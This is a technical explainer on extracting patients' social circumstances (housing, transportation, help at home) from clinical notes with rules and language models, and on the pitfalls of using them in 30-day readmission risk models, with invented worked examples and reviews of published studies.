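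Rules take little computing power and are easy to inspect, but they find only what their writers thought of. The program that Wang and colleagues wrote missed "Section 8", a federal rent subsidy, and could not tell that a patient who owns several homes is securely housed. It also mistook eating problems caused by gut disease for a lack of food. Rules can still score higher than a language model in a flawed test. In a comparison by Patra and colleagues, rules beat a language model at finding social isolation, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the rules closely copying the annotators' rule book.

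Fine-tuning needs many examples of each factor, and some factors are rare. Of the 29,869 sentences in Guevara and colleagues' training set, 20 were about housing problems. Prompting needs no training set, but it needs as good a test set as the other methods. A prompted model is the sensible first choice for a hospital starting now. Fine-tuning a smaller model makes sense if the hospital has no approved way to run a large one on patient data.

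Here is an invented prompt for the four factors above:

```
Read the clinical note below and report four social factors.

housing: stable | at_risk | homeless | unspecified
   at_risk = has a home but may lose it
transportation: adequate | lacking | unspecified
help_at_home: available | none | unspecified
   "Lives alone" by itself does not mean none.
living_situation: alone | with_others | facility | unspecified

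A prompt for extracting social circumstances from clinical notes can tell the language model to report only the patient's present situation, leaving out relatives' problems, past problems and problems that are only possible. If the note does not mention a factor, the model should answer "unspecified". It should judge each factor separately, without inferring it from another factor or from age, sex, race, insurance, alcohol or drugs. For every value except "unspecified", it should copy the words of the note that support it. It should return only JSON.

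Note: [text of the note]
```

JSON is a text format that other programs can read. A correct output for Mr. R.'s note would be:

```
{
 "housing": {"value": "at_risk",
   "evidence": "Landlord wants him out by the 30th."},
 "transportation": {"value": "lacking",
   "evidence": "No car, and the bus no longer stops near him."},
 "help_at_home": {"value": "none",
   "evidence": "Nobody to help with pills or daily weights."},
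 "living_situation": {"value": "alone",
   "evidence": "On his own since his wife died."}
}
```

The evidence field lets a nurse check a finding in seconds, and a simple program can confirm that the quoted words occur in the note. This check catches errors like those described in *Using reasoning LLMs to extract SDOH events from clinical notes* (Dogan, Yu and Peng, 2026), where a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, sometimes reported facts from the annotated examples in its prompt instead of the patient's note.

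Examples still help larger models. On 30 test notes, Dogan and colleagues raised o4-mini's F1 from 0.786 with no examples to 0.881 with 50, but 100 examples lowered it to 0.756. Wang and colleagues got the best precision on detailed values by using five cases that their annotators had disagreed on, each with an explanation of the answer. Examples also need proofreading, since one published by Dogan and colleagues labels a patient who lives alone as living with others.

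The wording of the prompt also affects the balance between precision and recall. Wang and colleagues tested a strict prompt that required explicit evidence, a liberal one that accepted reasonable guesses, and one in between. The strict prompt had the highest precision and the liberal prompt the highest recall, so a hospital should decide whether false positives or missed cases are worse before writing the prompt.

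Processing a hospital's notes this way is affordable. Wang and colleagues used keywords to pick out passages, each with 150 characters of text on either side, and sent only those to the language model. They estimated a cost of $0.008 per passage for o4-mini and $0.029 for GPT-5. If each of the invented hospital's 10,000 discharges produced 30 passages, a year would cost about $2,400 with o4-mini or $8,700 with GPT-5. However, any passage the keywords miss is not sent to the model.

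### The 2024 comparison with diagnosis codes

Later researchers often compare their results with those of Guevara and colleagues, who annotated 800 notes from 770 radiotherapy patients in Boston, sentence by sentence. One task was to find any mention of the six factors, and the other was to find adverse mentions, such as unemployment or lack of transportation or social support. Guevara's team fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, and several sizes of Flan-T5, an open model from Google. Because only 3% of the training sentences mentioned any factor, they also had GPT-3.5 write artificial examples, which mainly helped the smaller models. The best macro-F1 was about 0.70 on both tasks.

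The researchers could not send patients' notes to OpenAI's models, so they compared those models with their own fine-tuned model on 480 sentences that GPT-3.5 had written and people had checked. The fine-tuned model was better at finding any mention of a social factor, with a macro-F1 of 0.92 against 0.88 for GPT-4 given ten examples. GPT-4 was better at finding adverse mentions, at 0.90 against 0.86. The confidence intervals were wide, and every sentence contained a social factor, so the test could not measure how often either model would flag a sentence without one. The test is weak evidence of which approach was better on real notes, and newer models have since replaced all of these.

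In the study's best-known result, the fine-tuned model identified 45 (93.8%) of the 48 patients in the test set whose notes mentioned at least one adverse factor, while Z codes identified one (2.0%). This is strong evidence that codes miss what staff write, and it agrees with what Navathe and colleagues had found earlier. It is weaker evidence that the model was accurate, because a patient counted as identified if the model found one adverse factor, even if it missed others. The adverse factors included being single and having a child under 18, which are easy to spot and which hospitals would rarely code as problems. The 93.8% also measures recall, so it leaves out false positives. When Guevara and colleagues scored each factor separately for each patient, the macro-F1 was 0.71 for the model and 0.17 for the codes.

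The model also did worse on notes from another Boston hospital. Its macro-F1 for any mention fell from 0.70 on the original test set to 0.55 on MIMIC-III, a public database of that hospital's de-identified intensive care records. The housing figures are hardly informative, since the original test set had four sentences about housing problems and the MIMIC-III set had three.

### Systems since 2025

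Keloth, Selek, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well extraction models transfer between institutions in *Social Determinants of Health Extraction From Clinical Notes Across Institutions*. They annotated 21 factors in notes from four places, which their 2024 preprint, *Large Language Models for Social Determinants of Health Information Extraction*, lists as a psychiatric hospital and a physicians' practice in Texas, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and the Mayo Clinic. A fine-tuned LLaMA model reached a micro-F1 above 0.90 for naming the factors and above 0.84 for giving their values as well. Models trained on notes from one place did worse on notes from another. Documentation habits and the mix of factors differed considerably between the institutions, so a published score is a poor predictor of how a model will perform at a hospital that was not in the study.

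The average also does not show the large differences between factors. Wang and colleagues report that macro-F1 in the same study ranged from 0.53 to 0.84 across the four institutions, well below the micro-F1, so the model must have done much worse on rare factors than on common ones.

Other researchers have tried to avoid large annotated training sets. *SDOH-GPT* (Consoli, Wang and colleagues) instead gives a language model a few examples of each task. *SBDH-Reader* (Gu, He and colleagues, 2025) also uses a large language model and covers behavior as well as social circumstances.

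The 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues is the most useful for a hospital choosing a method, because it tested rules and seven prompted OpenAI models on the same 226 passages from 171 patients. For broad factors, the rules had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.68. GPT-5 with five examples had the same precision and a recall of 0.84. Adding the rules' findings to the majority vote of three o4-mini prompts gave a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.90. The small models did about as well as GPT-5 and cost much less. Only 11 of the 226 passages had specific diagnosis codes for the same factors within a week of the note.

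The rules probably scored higher here than they would on ordinary notes, because Wang and colleagues chose the test passages using the rules' own keywords. The test set therefore contained few statements that the keywords would miss. They also tested the model on 500 passages chosen without keywords and found few false positives, but only 42 of those passages contained a social factor.

Dogan and colleagues set a more detailed task, in which models extracted events (a factor with its status, type and timing) from social history sections that researchers had annotated for a 2022 competition. With o4-mini they reached a micro-F1 of 0.866, close to the 0.889 of the competition's best team, whose system needed training on annotated notes. They then reviewed 78 apparent errors in 100 records and attributed 23 to faults in the answer key or the scoring. In 21 of the other 55, the model had reported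 only one of several events of the same kind. It also failed to recognize "on the streets" as homelessness.

Khan and colleagues had language models read each note separately for eight social codes, then combined the findings for each of 139 MIMIC-III admissions. GPT-5-mini had a recall of 94.8% for homelessness and 84.5% for unemployment, but only 52.8% for having no one at home who could give care. That last estimate is rough because only 12 admissions had the factor. The prompt also told the models to require strong evidence and to prefer missing a code to assigning a false one. A hospital that used the same prompt would probably find most homeless patients but miss many people like Mr. R., who has nobody to help with his pills.

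The table gives micro-averaged results for these systems.

| System | What it had to extract | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, rules | 23 values in selected passages | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Wang and colleagues, o4-mini with five examples | Same | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-5 with five examples | Same | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Dogan and colleagues, o4-mini | Events in social history sections | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
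| Khan and colleagues, GPT-5-mini | Eight codes in whole admissions | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Only the first three rows of the table are comparable, because the others come from different tasks and notes. Rajwal, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*, reviewed the wider literature and also found that methods and study quality varied too much for easy comparison. The models in the table date from 2025, so a hospital can expect somewhat better results from current ones.

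### Errors from irrelevant cues

A model can have a good F1 and still make most of its errors on certain kinds of patients. One cause is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that often accompanies the right answer but is not evidence for it. Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, tested for this by counting how often a model reported drug use from MIMIC-III social history sections of patients with no recorded drug use. Llama-3.1-70B, given only instructions, did so in 66% of the notes that recorded alcohol use and 29% of the others.

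To check whether alcohol was the cause, they deleted the mentions of it, and the 66% fell to 55%. The mentions therefore explain part of the difference, but most of it remained, so something else about these notes must also mislead the model. Smoking is a likely candidate, as it had a similar effect.

Several changes to the method reduced the false findings in the notes that recorded alcohol use:

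| Method | False drug use, notes with alcohol | False drug use, notes without |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, instructions only | 66% | 29% |
| With three examples | 48% | 12% |
| With a warning to judge each factor separately | 41% | 5% |
| With instructions to reason step by step | 34% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning | 32% | 12% |

None of these removed the gap. The warning in the example prompt above is worth including, but a hospital should not count on it.

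With instructions alone, Llama-3.1-70B also wrongly reported drug use more often for men who drank (71%) than for women who drank (54%). Judging from the percentages, the comparison covered only 104 men and 41 women, so chance could explain much of this gap, and another model, Qwen-72B, made the mistake more often for women. Sakib and colleagues tested older open models, and only on drug use. A model could easily make the same kind of error about housing, for instance by inferring homelessness from drug use or a psychiatric diagnosis. To check, a hospital can take patients whose notes describe stable housing and compare how often the model wrongly labels those with and without a drug problem as homeless.

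Guevara and colleagues tested whether a patient's described race or gender changes the models' answers. They had GPT-4 insert descriptions into artificial sentences, so that a sentence about a widower became one about a Hispanic widower, and ran both versions through their fine-tuned models and ChatGPT. The added description should not affect whether the patient has a job or a ride. When detecting any mention of a social factor, the fine-tuned models changed their answer in 14.3% of the pairs and ChatGPT in 21.5%. When detecting only adverse mentions, they changed it in 9.9% and 18.2%, respectively. ChatGPT also changed its answer significantly more often when the added gender was female than when it was male. The differences between racial groups were not significant, but the samples were small.

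These percentages show that the models were unstable, but not that they were biased against a group, because any added word might change an answer. A hospital repeating the test should also insert a neutral description, such as "left-handed", and use its rate of changed answers as the baseline. It should count the pairs in which the description made the model miss a true finding separately from those in which it made the model add a false one. If adding "Black" makes the model miss true housing problems more often than adding "left-handed" does, the extraction will tend to understate the needs of Black patients whose race appears in their notes.

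De-identification can also cause errors. In *Using Large Language Models to Abstract Complex Social Determinants of Health*, Ralevski, Taiyab and colleagues (2024) found lower recall when they extracted housing instability from de-identified copies of notes than from the originals. Removing names, places and dates probably removes evidence, such as the name of a shelter. Hospitals often develop models on de-identified notes because the privacy rules are easier to meet. They should test the models again on original notes if the finished system will use those.

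### False findings about rare circumstances

Even accurate extraction produces many false findings when the circumstance is rare. Take a factor that affects 2% of 10,000 patients, and an extraction with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity. Specificity is the share of patients without the factor for whom the extraction correctly reports none. Of the 200 patients with the factor, it finds 160. Of the 9,800 without it, it wrongly flags 2%, or 196. Only 160 of the 356 positives, or 45%, are true. In general, with prevalence p:

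Precision = p × sensitivity / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

The same extraction gives very different precision at different prevalences:

| Share of patients with the factor | Precision at 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 5% | 68% |
| 2% | 45% |
| 0.5% | 17% |

A published precision therefore means little without the prevalence in the test set. Khan and colleagues report 100% precision for homelessness, but 97 of their 139 admissions involved homeless patients. The model made no false findings among the other 42, but with so few admissions the actual false-finding rate could still be as high as about 7%. At that rate, a hospital where 1% of patients are homeless would get about seven false findings for every true one.

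If a single note is enough to flag a patient, longer stays lead to more false flags. Suppose the extraction wrongly reports a housing problem in 0.5% of the notes of stably housed patients. A stably housed patient with 20 notes then has a 1 − 0.995^20, or about 10%, chance of at least one false finding, if the errors are independent. Patients with more chronic conditions have longer stays and more notes, so the system would also record more false social problems for them.

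To reach 90% precision at 2% prevalence and 80% sensitivity, the extraction would need a specificity of about 99.8%. Having a person check the positives is usually easier. In the example, someone would have to read the quoted evidence for 356 patients out of 10,000, which might take a few days. This check would not find the 40 patients whom the extraction missed.

### Error rates by group

A hospital should calculate recall and precision separately for each group of patients it intends to compare. Precision is easier to calculate, since staff can read all the notes the system flags. Recall requires annotated notes from patients who have the factor, and these are scarce. If recall is about 80%, the hospital needs about 62 of these notes per group to estimate it to within 10 percentage points, and about 246 to estimate it to within 5.

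Comparing recall between two groups takes more positives. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% recall in one group and 70% in the other, at the usual 5% significance level, the hospital needs about 290 positives in each group. About 80 in each are enough to detect a difference between 80% and 60%. Wang and colleagues found no significant differences by gender, race or ethnicity, but they warn that their groups were too small to show that the models are free of bias.

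In the invented hospital, staff record unstable housing for only 80 group B patients a year. Even if annotators read every group B note, they would need nearly four years of discharges to collect 290 positives. The hospital could pool several factors, such as housing, transportation and help at home, but a problem with one of them might then not show in the average. It could also share the work with other hospitals, as long as each checks its own notes separately.

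Searching for keywords can reduce the number of notes annotators have to read, but a test set made only of notes that contain the keywords will overstate recall. Suppose keywords pick out 200 of the 2,000 patients in group B, and annotators find documented unstable housing in 70 of them. The annotators then read the notes of a random 360 of the remaining 1,800 patients and find two more. Each of these two represents five patients, so the true total is about 80. If the extraction finds 64 of the 70 and neither of the other two, its recall is 91% among the keyword patients but only about 80% across the whole group. An estimate that depends on two patients is imprecise, so the hospital should read as many of the remaining notes as it can.

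Now suppose that the invented hospital's extraction finds 80% of the documented cases of unstable housing in both groups. At 98% specificity it would also produce about 194 false findings, which staff remove by reading the evidence. The risk model then receives this:

| Invented hospital | Unstably housed | Written down | Extracted | Share of affected patients the risk model sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
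| Group A | 320 | 224 | 179 | 56% |
| Group B | 200 | 80 | 64 | 32% |
| Both | 520 | 304 | 243 | 47% |

Comparing the extraction's recall between the groups would show no difference, because it is 80% in both. The gap comes from the notes, so the test set cannot show it. The extraction still leaves more affected patients among those whose housing is unspecified. They now make up 141 of 7,821 such patients in group A (1 in 55) and 136 of 1,936 in group B (1 in 14).

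## Turning what the notes say into model inputs

Extraction gives Mr. R. a housing value of "at risk", but a risk model such as a logistic regression needs numbers. The usual solution is to choose one value as the reference and give every other value its own column of zeros and ones. If the reference is "stable", Mr. R. gets a 1 in the "at risk" column and a 0 in the columns for "homeless" and "unspecified". The model then estimates how much higher or lower the odds of readmission are for each of these values than for stable housing. Poor choices at this step can make a real effect look half as large or make an effect appear where none exists.

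### Coding "unspecified"

When a patient's housing is "unspecified" in the notes, a hospital can treat that as no housing problem, as missing data to drop or fill in, or as a separate category. The best choice depends on why staff wrote nothing about housing.

Suppose that in the invented hospital, 15% of stably housed patients and 25% of unstably housed patients are readmitted within 30 days, a total of 1,552 of the 10,000 patients. The extraction, after staff have checked it, finds 243 unstably housed patients. Suppose also that the notes describe housing as stable for 2,500 patients, and that staff mostly asked about housing when a patient was frail or stayed a long time.

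| Housing in the notes | Patients | Readmitted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable | 243 | 61 | 25% |
| Stable | 2,500 | 525 | 21% |
| Unspecified | 7,257 | 966 | 13% |

Patients whose notes record stable housing are readmitted more often than patients whose notes don't mention housing. This is because staff asked the sicker patients about housing, not because stable housing is harmful. As a result, "unspecified" has become a sign of good health.

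If the hospital treats "unspecified" as absent, it compares 25% with 15.3%, which is close to the true difference of 10 points. If it drops the unspecified patients, it compares 25% with 21%, and most of the effect disappears. If it gives "unspecified" its own column, the model learns all three rates. This option will usually predict best, but the model partly learns whom the staff chose to ask. The model also assigns the lowest predicted risk to a group that includes 277 unstably housed patients whose true risk is 25%.

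The third option is also the most fragile. If the hospital starts asking every patient about housing, about 6,980 stably housed patients move from "unspecified" to "stable". The model would then predict that 21% of them, or 1,466, will be readmitted, when the real number is about 897. Including length of stay and chronic disease in the model should reduce this error, because they account for some of the difference between patients whom staff asked about housing and those they didn't.

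Filling gaps with values from similar patients assumes that patients with and without a note are alike once the other inputs are taken into account. Ronaghi, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Insight from Unstructured Data*, used this method on interviews with 65 people with diabetes. A language model scored topics such as housing and family support from 1 to 5, and entered −1 when a topic had not come up. A regression would have treated −1 as worse than the lowest score, so the team replaced these values, about 17% of the total, with estimates from similar patients. The best model explained less than 5% of the variation in blood sugar control, and the study was too small to show whether the method of filling gaps made any difference.

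Including whether a value is missing as a model input does not reliably make the model fairer. Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, added this input to readmission models and also reweighted patients by race. In hospital records of people with diabetes, the gap between racial groups in the share of patients flagged fell from 21 to 12 percentage points, and AUROC fell from 0.648 to 0.640. In a synthetic set of Medicare claims, the gap widened from 69 to 73 points. The study made both changes at once and used coded data, so it is only indirect evidence about notes.

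A hospital should keep "unspecified" as a separate value in its stored data, because merged values can't be separated later. It can then fit the model twice, once with "unspecified" as its own column and once with it merged into "stable". A large effect for "unspecified" after adjustment for illness is a warning that the model depends on the staff's documentation habits.

### Flags, counts and dates

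The simplest input is a yes/no flag that is set to yes if any note mentions the problem. Its weakness is that longer stays produce more notes, and therefore more true mentions and more false findings.

Suppose 10% of 10,000 patients have nobody to help at home, and that this has no effect on readmission. Half of the 10,000 have short stays, with 5 notes each and a 10% readmission rate. The other half have long stays, with 40 notes each and a 20% readmission rate. Each note for a patient without help has a 5% chance of mentioning the lack of help.

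| | Without help | Chance of at least one mention | Flagged | Flagged and readmitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short stays | 500 | 1 − 0.95^5 = 23% | 113 | 11 |
| Long stays | 500 | 1 − 0.95^40 = 87% | 436 | 87 |
| Both | 1,000 | | 549 | 98 |

Of the flagged patients, 17.9% are readmitted, compared with 14.8% of the others. The difference is zero among short stays and among long stays. A model without length of stay would show a false 3-point effect, because the flag partly measures how long the patient stayed. Including length of stay will remove most of this effect, and also including the number of notes may remove more.

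Counting mentions makes the problem worse. A patient without help would average 0.25 mentions in 5 notes and 2 in 40. Staff also copy old text into new notes, so a single remark on the first day can become ten mentions by the tenth day.

Dates are more useful. If a March note describes a patient as homeless and a July note describes her as living with her daughter, a homelessness flag set by any of her notes is wrong in August, while a rule that uses the most recent statement is right. The time since the statement can be a second input, because a two-year-old remark about a car is weaker evidence than one from yesterday. Mr. R.'s note also gives a future date, the 30th, when his landlord wants him out. It matters a good deal whether that date falls inside the 30-day readmission window, but an "at risk" column doesn't record it.

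### How extraction errors shrink an effect

Errors in a yes/no input usually pull its estimated effect toward zero, because they mix the two groups that the model compares. If the errors have nothing to do with readmission, the size of the distortion is easy to calculate:

Observed difference = true difference × (P + N − 1)

P is the share of flagged patients who have the problem, and N is the share of unflagged patients who don't. In the invented hospital, the extraction also produces 194 false findings before staff check them, although about four of the patients with these findings are unstably housed anyway.

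| Input | Flagged | P | N | Return rate, flagged | Return rate, others | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True housing status | 520 | 100% | 100% | 25.0% | 15.0% | 1.89 |
| Extraction, checked by staff | 243 | 100% | 97.2% | 25.0% | 15.3% | 1.85 |
| Extraction, unchecked | 437 | 56.6% | 97.2% | 20.7% | 15.3% | 1.44 |

An odds ratio is the odds of readmission in one group divided by the odds in the other, so 1 means no difference. The false findings cause nearly all the error in the estimate. Missing more than half of the affected patients barely changes it, because the 277 missed patients are a small share of almost 10,000. Missed cases matter more when the circumstance is common. If 40% of patients lived alone and the notes recorded this for only half of them, a quarter of the unflagged patients would live alone, and the estimated effect would shrink by a quarter.

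Even with a nearly correct estimate, the model gives the 277 missed patients a risk of about 15% when it should be 25%. These patients make up a larger share of the unstably housed patients in group B than in group A.

The formula fails when errors are related to readmission. Long stays produce more false findings, and these patients are also readmitted more often, so the two distortions can push the odds ratio in opposite directions. Its size alone doesn't show which had the larger effect.

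### Notes written after the prediction

Leakage is the use in training of information that would not exist at the time of prediction. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* compares it to accidentally unblinding a clinical trial. Notes leak easily because staff keep writing after a patient leaves. If Mr. R. goes home at 2 p.m. on day 5 and the hospital wants his score at that moment, his record might look like this:

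| Time | Invented note | Available at 2 p.m. on day 5? |
|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | Social worker: "Two months behind on rent." | Yes |
| Day 5, begun at 11 a.m., signed at 6 p.m. | Discharge note with his housing, transportation and lack of help | No |
| Day 8 | Phone call: "No ride to the pharmacy." | No |
| Day 27 | Emergency department: "Evicted last week, sleeping in his car." | No |

Staff wrote the last note only because he was readmitted. In the invented hospital, staff record unstable housing during the first stay for 304 patients, of whom 76 return. Another 216 patients have unstable housing that nobody records during the first stay, and 54 of them return. If the staff who readmit those 54 always ask about housing and record the answer, a dataset that includes the later notes will have 358 patients with a recorded problem, of whom 130 returned, or 36%. The true rate among patients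 with unstable housing is 25%. A model trained on that dataset will look excellent in testing, but it will overestimate the risk of every patient it flags in use, when the later notes don't exist yet. This mistake isn't hypothetical, since studies at Vanderbilt used notes written up to 30 days after discharge.

Diagnosis codes finalized after a stay can leak the outcome into a model's inputs. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, used only such codes to predict death in the hospital for 422,534 admissions. Simple models reached an AUROC of about 0.97, helped by codes such as brain death and palliative care. Of 92 published studies that predicted events in the same admission, 37 had used such codes. Readmission models make their predictions later, but coders may still be working after the patient leaves, so a hospital that needs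 scores at discharge can't assume it will have that stay's Z codes or the codes for the comorbidity points in LACE.

Ramadan and colleagues also found that a code for a superficial eye injury was among the strongest inputs to one model. They suggest that clinicians take the time to document minor problems when a patient is stable. A remark about a bus route could similarly indicate that the ward was quiet when the note was written.

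They recommend selecting data by the time the record system stored it, because other timestamps can be misleading. In the example, the discharge note is dated day 5 but arrives four hours late. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) applies the same principle to its training examples, giving the model only what staff had documented by the time of prediction. *From Sentiment to Signal*, which concerns critical care, recommends repeating the analysis without the last 24 and 48 hours of notes. This is a harsh test for readmission, because social workers write much of what they know about a patient's home on the last day. If AUROC falls, those notes are worth reading to see what the model was using.

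The hospital can also change when it makes the prediction. Waiting for the signed discharge note gives the model more social facts, but a score that arrives at 6 p.m. is too late to help arrange a ride home at 2 p.m. Whichever time the hospital picks, it has to train and test the model only on notes written by that point in each patient's stay.

### A worked case from heart failure

In *Mining Social Determinants of Health for Heart Failure Patient 30-Day Readmission*, Shao, Kang and colleagues (2025) estimated odds ratios for social factors recorded in 3,604 discharge notes from 2,065 heart-failure patients in MIMIC-III. For each factor, they asked Llama-3.1-8B, without giving it examples, to choose from a list of values or answer "unspecified", then put the answers into a logistic regression. Most of the problems above appear in their results.

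The model's accuracy was 95.71% for transportation and 2.63% for insurance, in both cases because it almost always answered "unspecified". For transportation, that answer usually counted as correct because human annotators had rarely found anything either. The team checked the insurance answers against the coded field, which normally has a value, so "unspecified" usually counted as wrong. The model gave a value for transportation in 0.08% of the notes, about three, and none was correct. Shao and colleagues reasonably say that such small numbers can't show the model's true accuracy. The 95.71% can't show it either, because a program that always answered "unspecified" would have done at least as well.

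| Input | Notes where the model gave a value | Share of those correct | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Published p | p implied by the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited transportation | 0.08% | 0% | 2.07 (0.88–4.87) | <0.05 | 0.10 |
| Positive social support | 1.47% | 11% | 0.58 (0.33–1.00) | <0.05 | 0.05 |
| Past tobacco use | 12.51% | 81% | 1.20 (0.99–1.46) | <0.05 | 0.07 |
| Medicare | 5.85% | 46% | 5.23 (0.93–29.29) | <0.05 | 0.06 |
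| Unspecified ethnicity | 6.38% | 74% | 1.73 (1.33–2.64) | <0.01 | 0.002 |

The second and third columns describe the factor as a whole, for example every answer about insurance. The last column comes from the width of each interval. A 95% interval that includes 1 should have a p-value above 0.05, so the published p-values for transportation, tobacco and Medicare contradict their intervals. One-sided tests, which look for an effect in only one direction, would explain all three mismatches, but the team does not mention using any.

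The transportation interval is also too narrow for three notes. With three, it would run from roughly 0.2 to 20, but the published interval implies about 20 notes with limited transportation. Perhaps the 0.08% counts only notes that annotators had also labeled, and the model found more cases in the rest. If so, nobody checked those extra cases, and the only cases anyone checked were wrong.

The ethnicity result shows how "unspecified" can act as a predictor. The model answered "unspecified" for ethnicity in about 94% of the notes, so if the regression used these answers, as the method describes, the odds ratio of 1.73 compares nearly everyone with the few patients whose notes stated their ethnicity. Shao and colleagues suggest data limitations, reporting bias or patients' reluctance as explanations. A difference in how certain notes were written could also produce this odds ratio. The estimate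 or one of its interval's bounds may also be a misprint, because the interval isn't centered on the estimate as the others are.

The study's design also limits its conclusions. Each example was a pair of consecutive intensive care admissions, so the study seems to compare patients who returned within 30 days with patients who returned later, leaving out those who never came back. That may be why 33% of the examples were readmissions, compared with a usual rate of nearly 25% for heart failure. Many patients contributed more than one note, which makes the confidence intervals too narrow unless the analysis accounts for this. The regression did not include severity of illness, length of stay or number of notes.

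The study shows that a hospital can run this kind of extraction on thousands of notes without training a model. It doesn't show that limited transportation doubles the odds of readmission, because the interval runs from a slight reduction to a nearly fivefold increase and the input may not have measured transportation. The team estimated associations and did not test predictions on new patients, so the study also doesn't show whether these inputs would improve a risk model.

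### Models that read the whole note

A hospital can skip extraction and train a language model to predict readmission directly from the text. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, did this at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. They trained a model called NYUTron on 7.25 million notes by hiding words and having it fill them in. They then fine-tuned it on about 500,000 discharge notes, each labeled with whether the patient was readmitted within 30 days. Its AUROC was 0.799, about 0.05 higher than that of a model using LACE's four inputs. In a live test in early 2022, it flagged about 13,000 of 29,286 discharges, including 2,692 of the 3,271 that led to readmission.

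Some of that advantage has little to do with social circumstances, because the label counted planned readmissions as well as unplanned ones. Physicians reviewed 100 of the readmissions that NYUTron had correctly predicted and found that 39 were planned. The model had given the planned ones an average probability of 82%, against 32% for the unplanned ones. A note that mentions next week's chemotherapy makes readmission easy to predict, and LACE has no input for that information.

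*Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor, Lang1, which was trained on clinical notes and web text. A version with a billion parameters scored 0.48 on readmission before fine-tuning, no better than guessing, and about 0.77 after. On MIMIC-III it scored 0.66 after fine-tuning on the New York notes and 0.68 after fine-tuning on MIMIC-III itself, so a hospital elsewhere should not expect 0.77. General models that the team tested without fine-tuning also did poorly on readmission, but those date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may do better.

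Models that take the whole note as input can use social facts missing from any predefined list, such as a dying spouse or a broken elevator, but their output doesn't show which facts they used. A nurse who sees a 40% readmission risk can't tell whether a lack of transportation contributed to it, but she could arrange a ride if she saw an extracted field reading "transportation: lacking". The hospital also can't calculate the model's recall for housing problems, because the model doesn't output them.

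These models did not use the whole note either. The developers of both kept only the first 512 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The average discharge note in their data had about 1,000 words, so this cutoff removed the second half of a typical note. If the doctor wrote "nobody to help with pills" near the end, it did not affect the score. Newer models don't need this limit, so a hospital should ask about it before buying such a system.

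### Recovering race from the text

Deleting explicit mentions of a fact from notes does not always stop a model from inferring it. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, deleted explicit mentions of race from nurses' notes for about 58,000 Black and White patients at two hospitals, in Boston and New York. They then trained models to identify each patient's self-reported race from the remaining text. The AUROC was 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. After they removed the 25 most predictive words for each race from the Boston notes, the AUROC was still 0.73. Forty-two physicians who read some of the same notes were right 54% of the time and usually described their answers as guesses.

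Some of the clues were medical, such as sickle cell disease, and some were about skin, since nurses wrote "pale" and "bruising" much more often for White patients. Others were social. Among married women in the Boston data, the word "husband" appeared in the notes of 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients. An extraction that looked for a partner at home would therefore find one less often for married Black women than for married White women. This is direct evidence of a gap in how nurses and doctors document something close to social support, although "family members" appeared more often for Black women and may partly make up for it.

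Models can also infer other details of a patient's life from notes. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used de-identified notes to predict which part of New York patients lived in, with an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.83 for the original notes and 0.59 for the diagnosis alone. They also predicted area income and type of insurance better than chance. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) found that a simple word-based classifier could infer race from language model summaries that rarely mentioned it, probably through illnesses, medications and social history.

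A model that can infer race will learn to use it only if race helps to predict the label. To test the effect of a biased label, Adam and colleagues took 2,014 Black and 2,014 White patients, randomly assigned an imaginary condition to half of them, and simulated a clinician who treated it less often in Black patients. A model trained on the redacted notes learned to recommend treatment less often for Black patients. When the clinician's treatment gap was 10 percentage points, the model's was 3, and when the clinician's was 30, the model's was nearly 10. The model's gaps were probably smaller because it could identify race only imperfectly.

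Leaving race or a social factor out of a whole-note model therefore gives little protection. If a hospital decided that homelessness should not affect the score and deleted the word "homeless", the shelter's name and the patient's frostbite would still be in the note. Leaving a factor out has more effect when the model uses extracted inputs instead of whole notes. The four factors in Mr. R.'s prompt allow only 144 combinations of values, while the notes in the simulation contained 54,432 different words. Even so, insurance and earlier emergency visits can partly stand in for a factor that the hospital has dropped.

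A hospital can measure how much its model's inputs reveal about patients' race by training a simple classifier to predict race from them. It should also keep race in the data it uses to check the model, because it can't compare errors between racial groups without it. Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An kept race for checking after excluding it from their models' inputs.

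## Testing whether the added inputs improve prediction

Once a hospital has inputs such as "transportation: lacking", it has to test whether they improve its risk model. In most published tests the improvement was small, and in several there was none. AUROC usually rose by less than 0.04 when researchers added social inputs to a model.

### A fair comparison

The hospital should train the same kind of model twice on the same patients, once with clinical inputs alone and once with the social inputs added, and then test both versions on patients who were not in the training data. Any other difference, such as in the algorithm, its settings or the cutoff time for notes, could make the social inputs look more or less useful than they are.

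To compare AUROC, the hospital should estimate the difference between the two versions, with a confidence interval for that difference. Both versions score the same patients, so an unusually hard set of test patients lowers both AUROCs but has little effect on the difference. To check calibration, the hospital should compare predicted and observed readmissions in the range of risk where it makes decisions.

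The hospital should also have both versions flag the same number of patients, then count how many of the patients flagged by each were readmitted. Suppose the invented hospital can help 1,500 of its 10,000 patients, and 1,552 patients return within 30 days.

| Invented hospital | Patients | Of these, readmitted |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions flag them | 1,350 | 470 |
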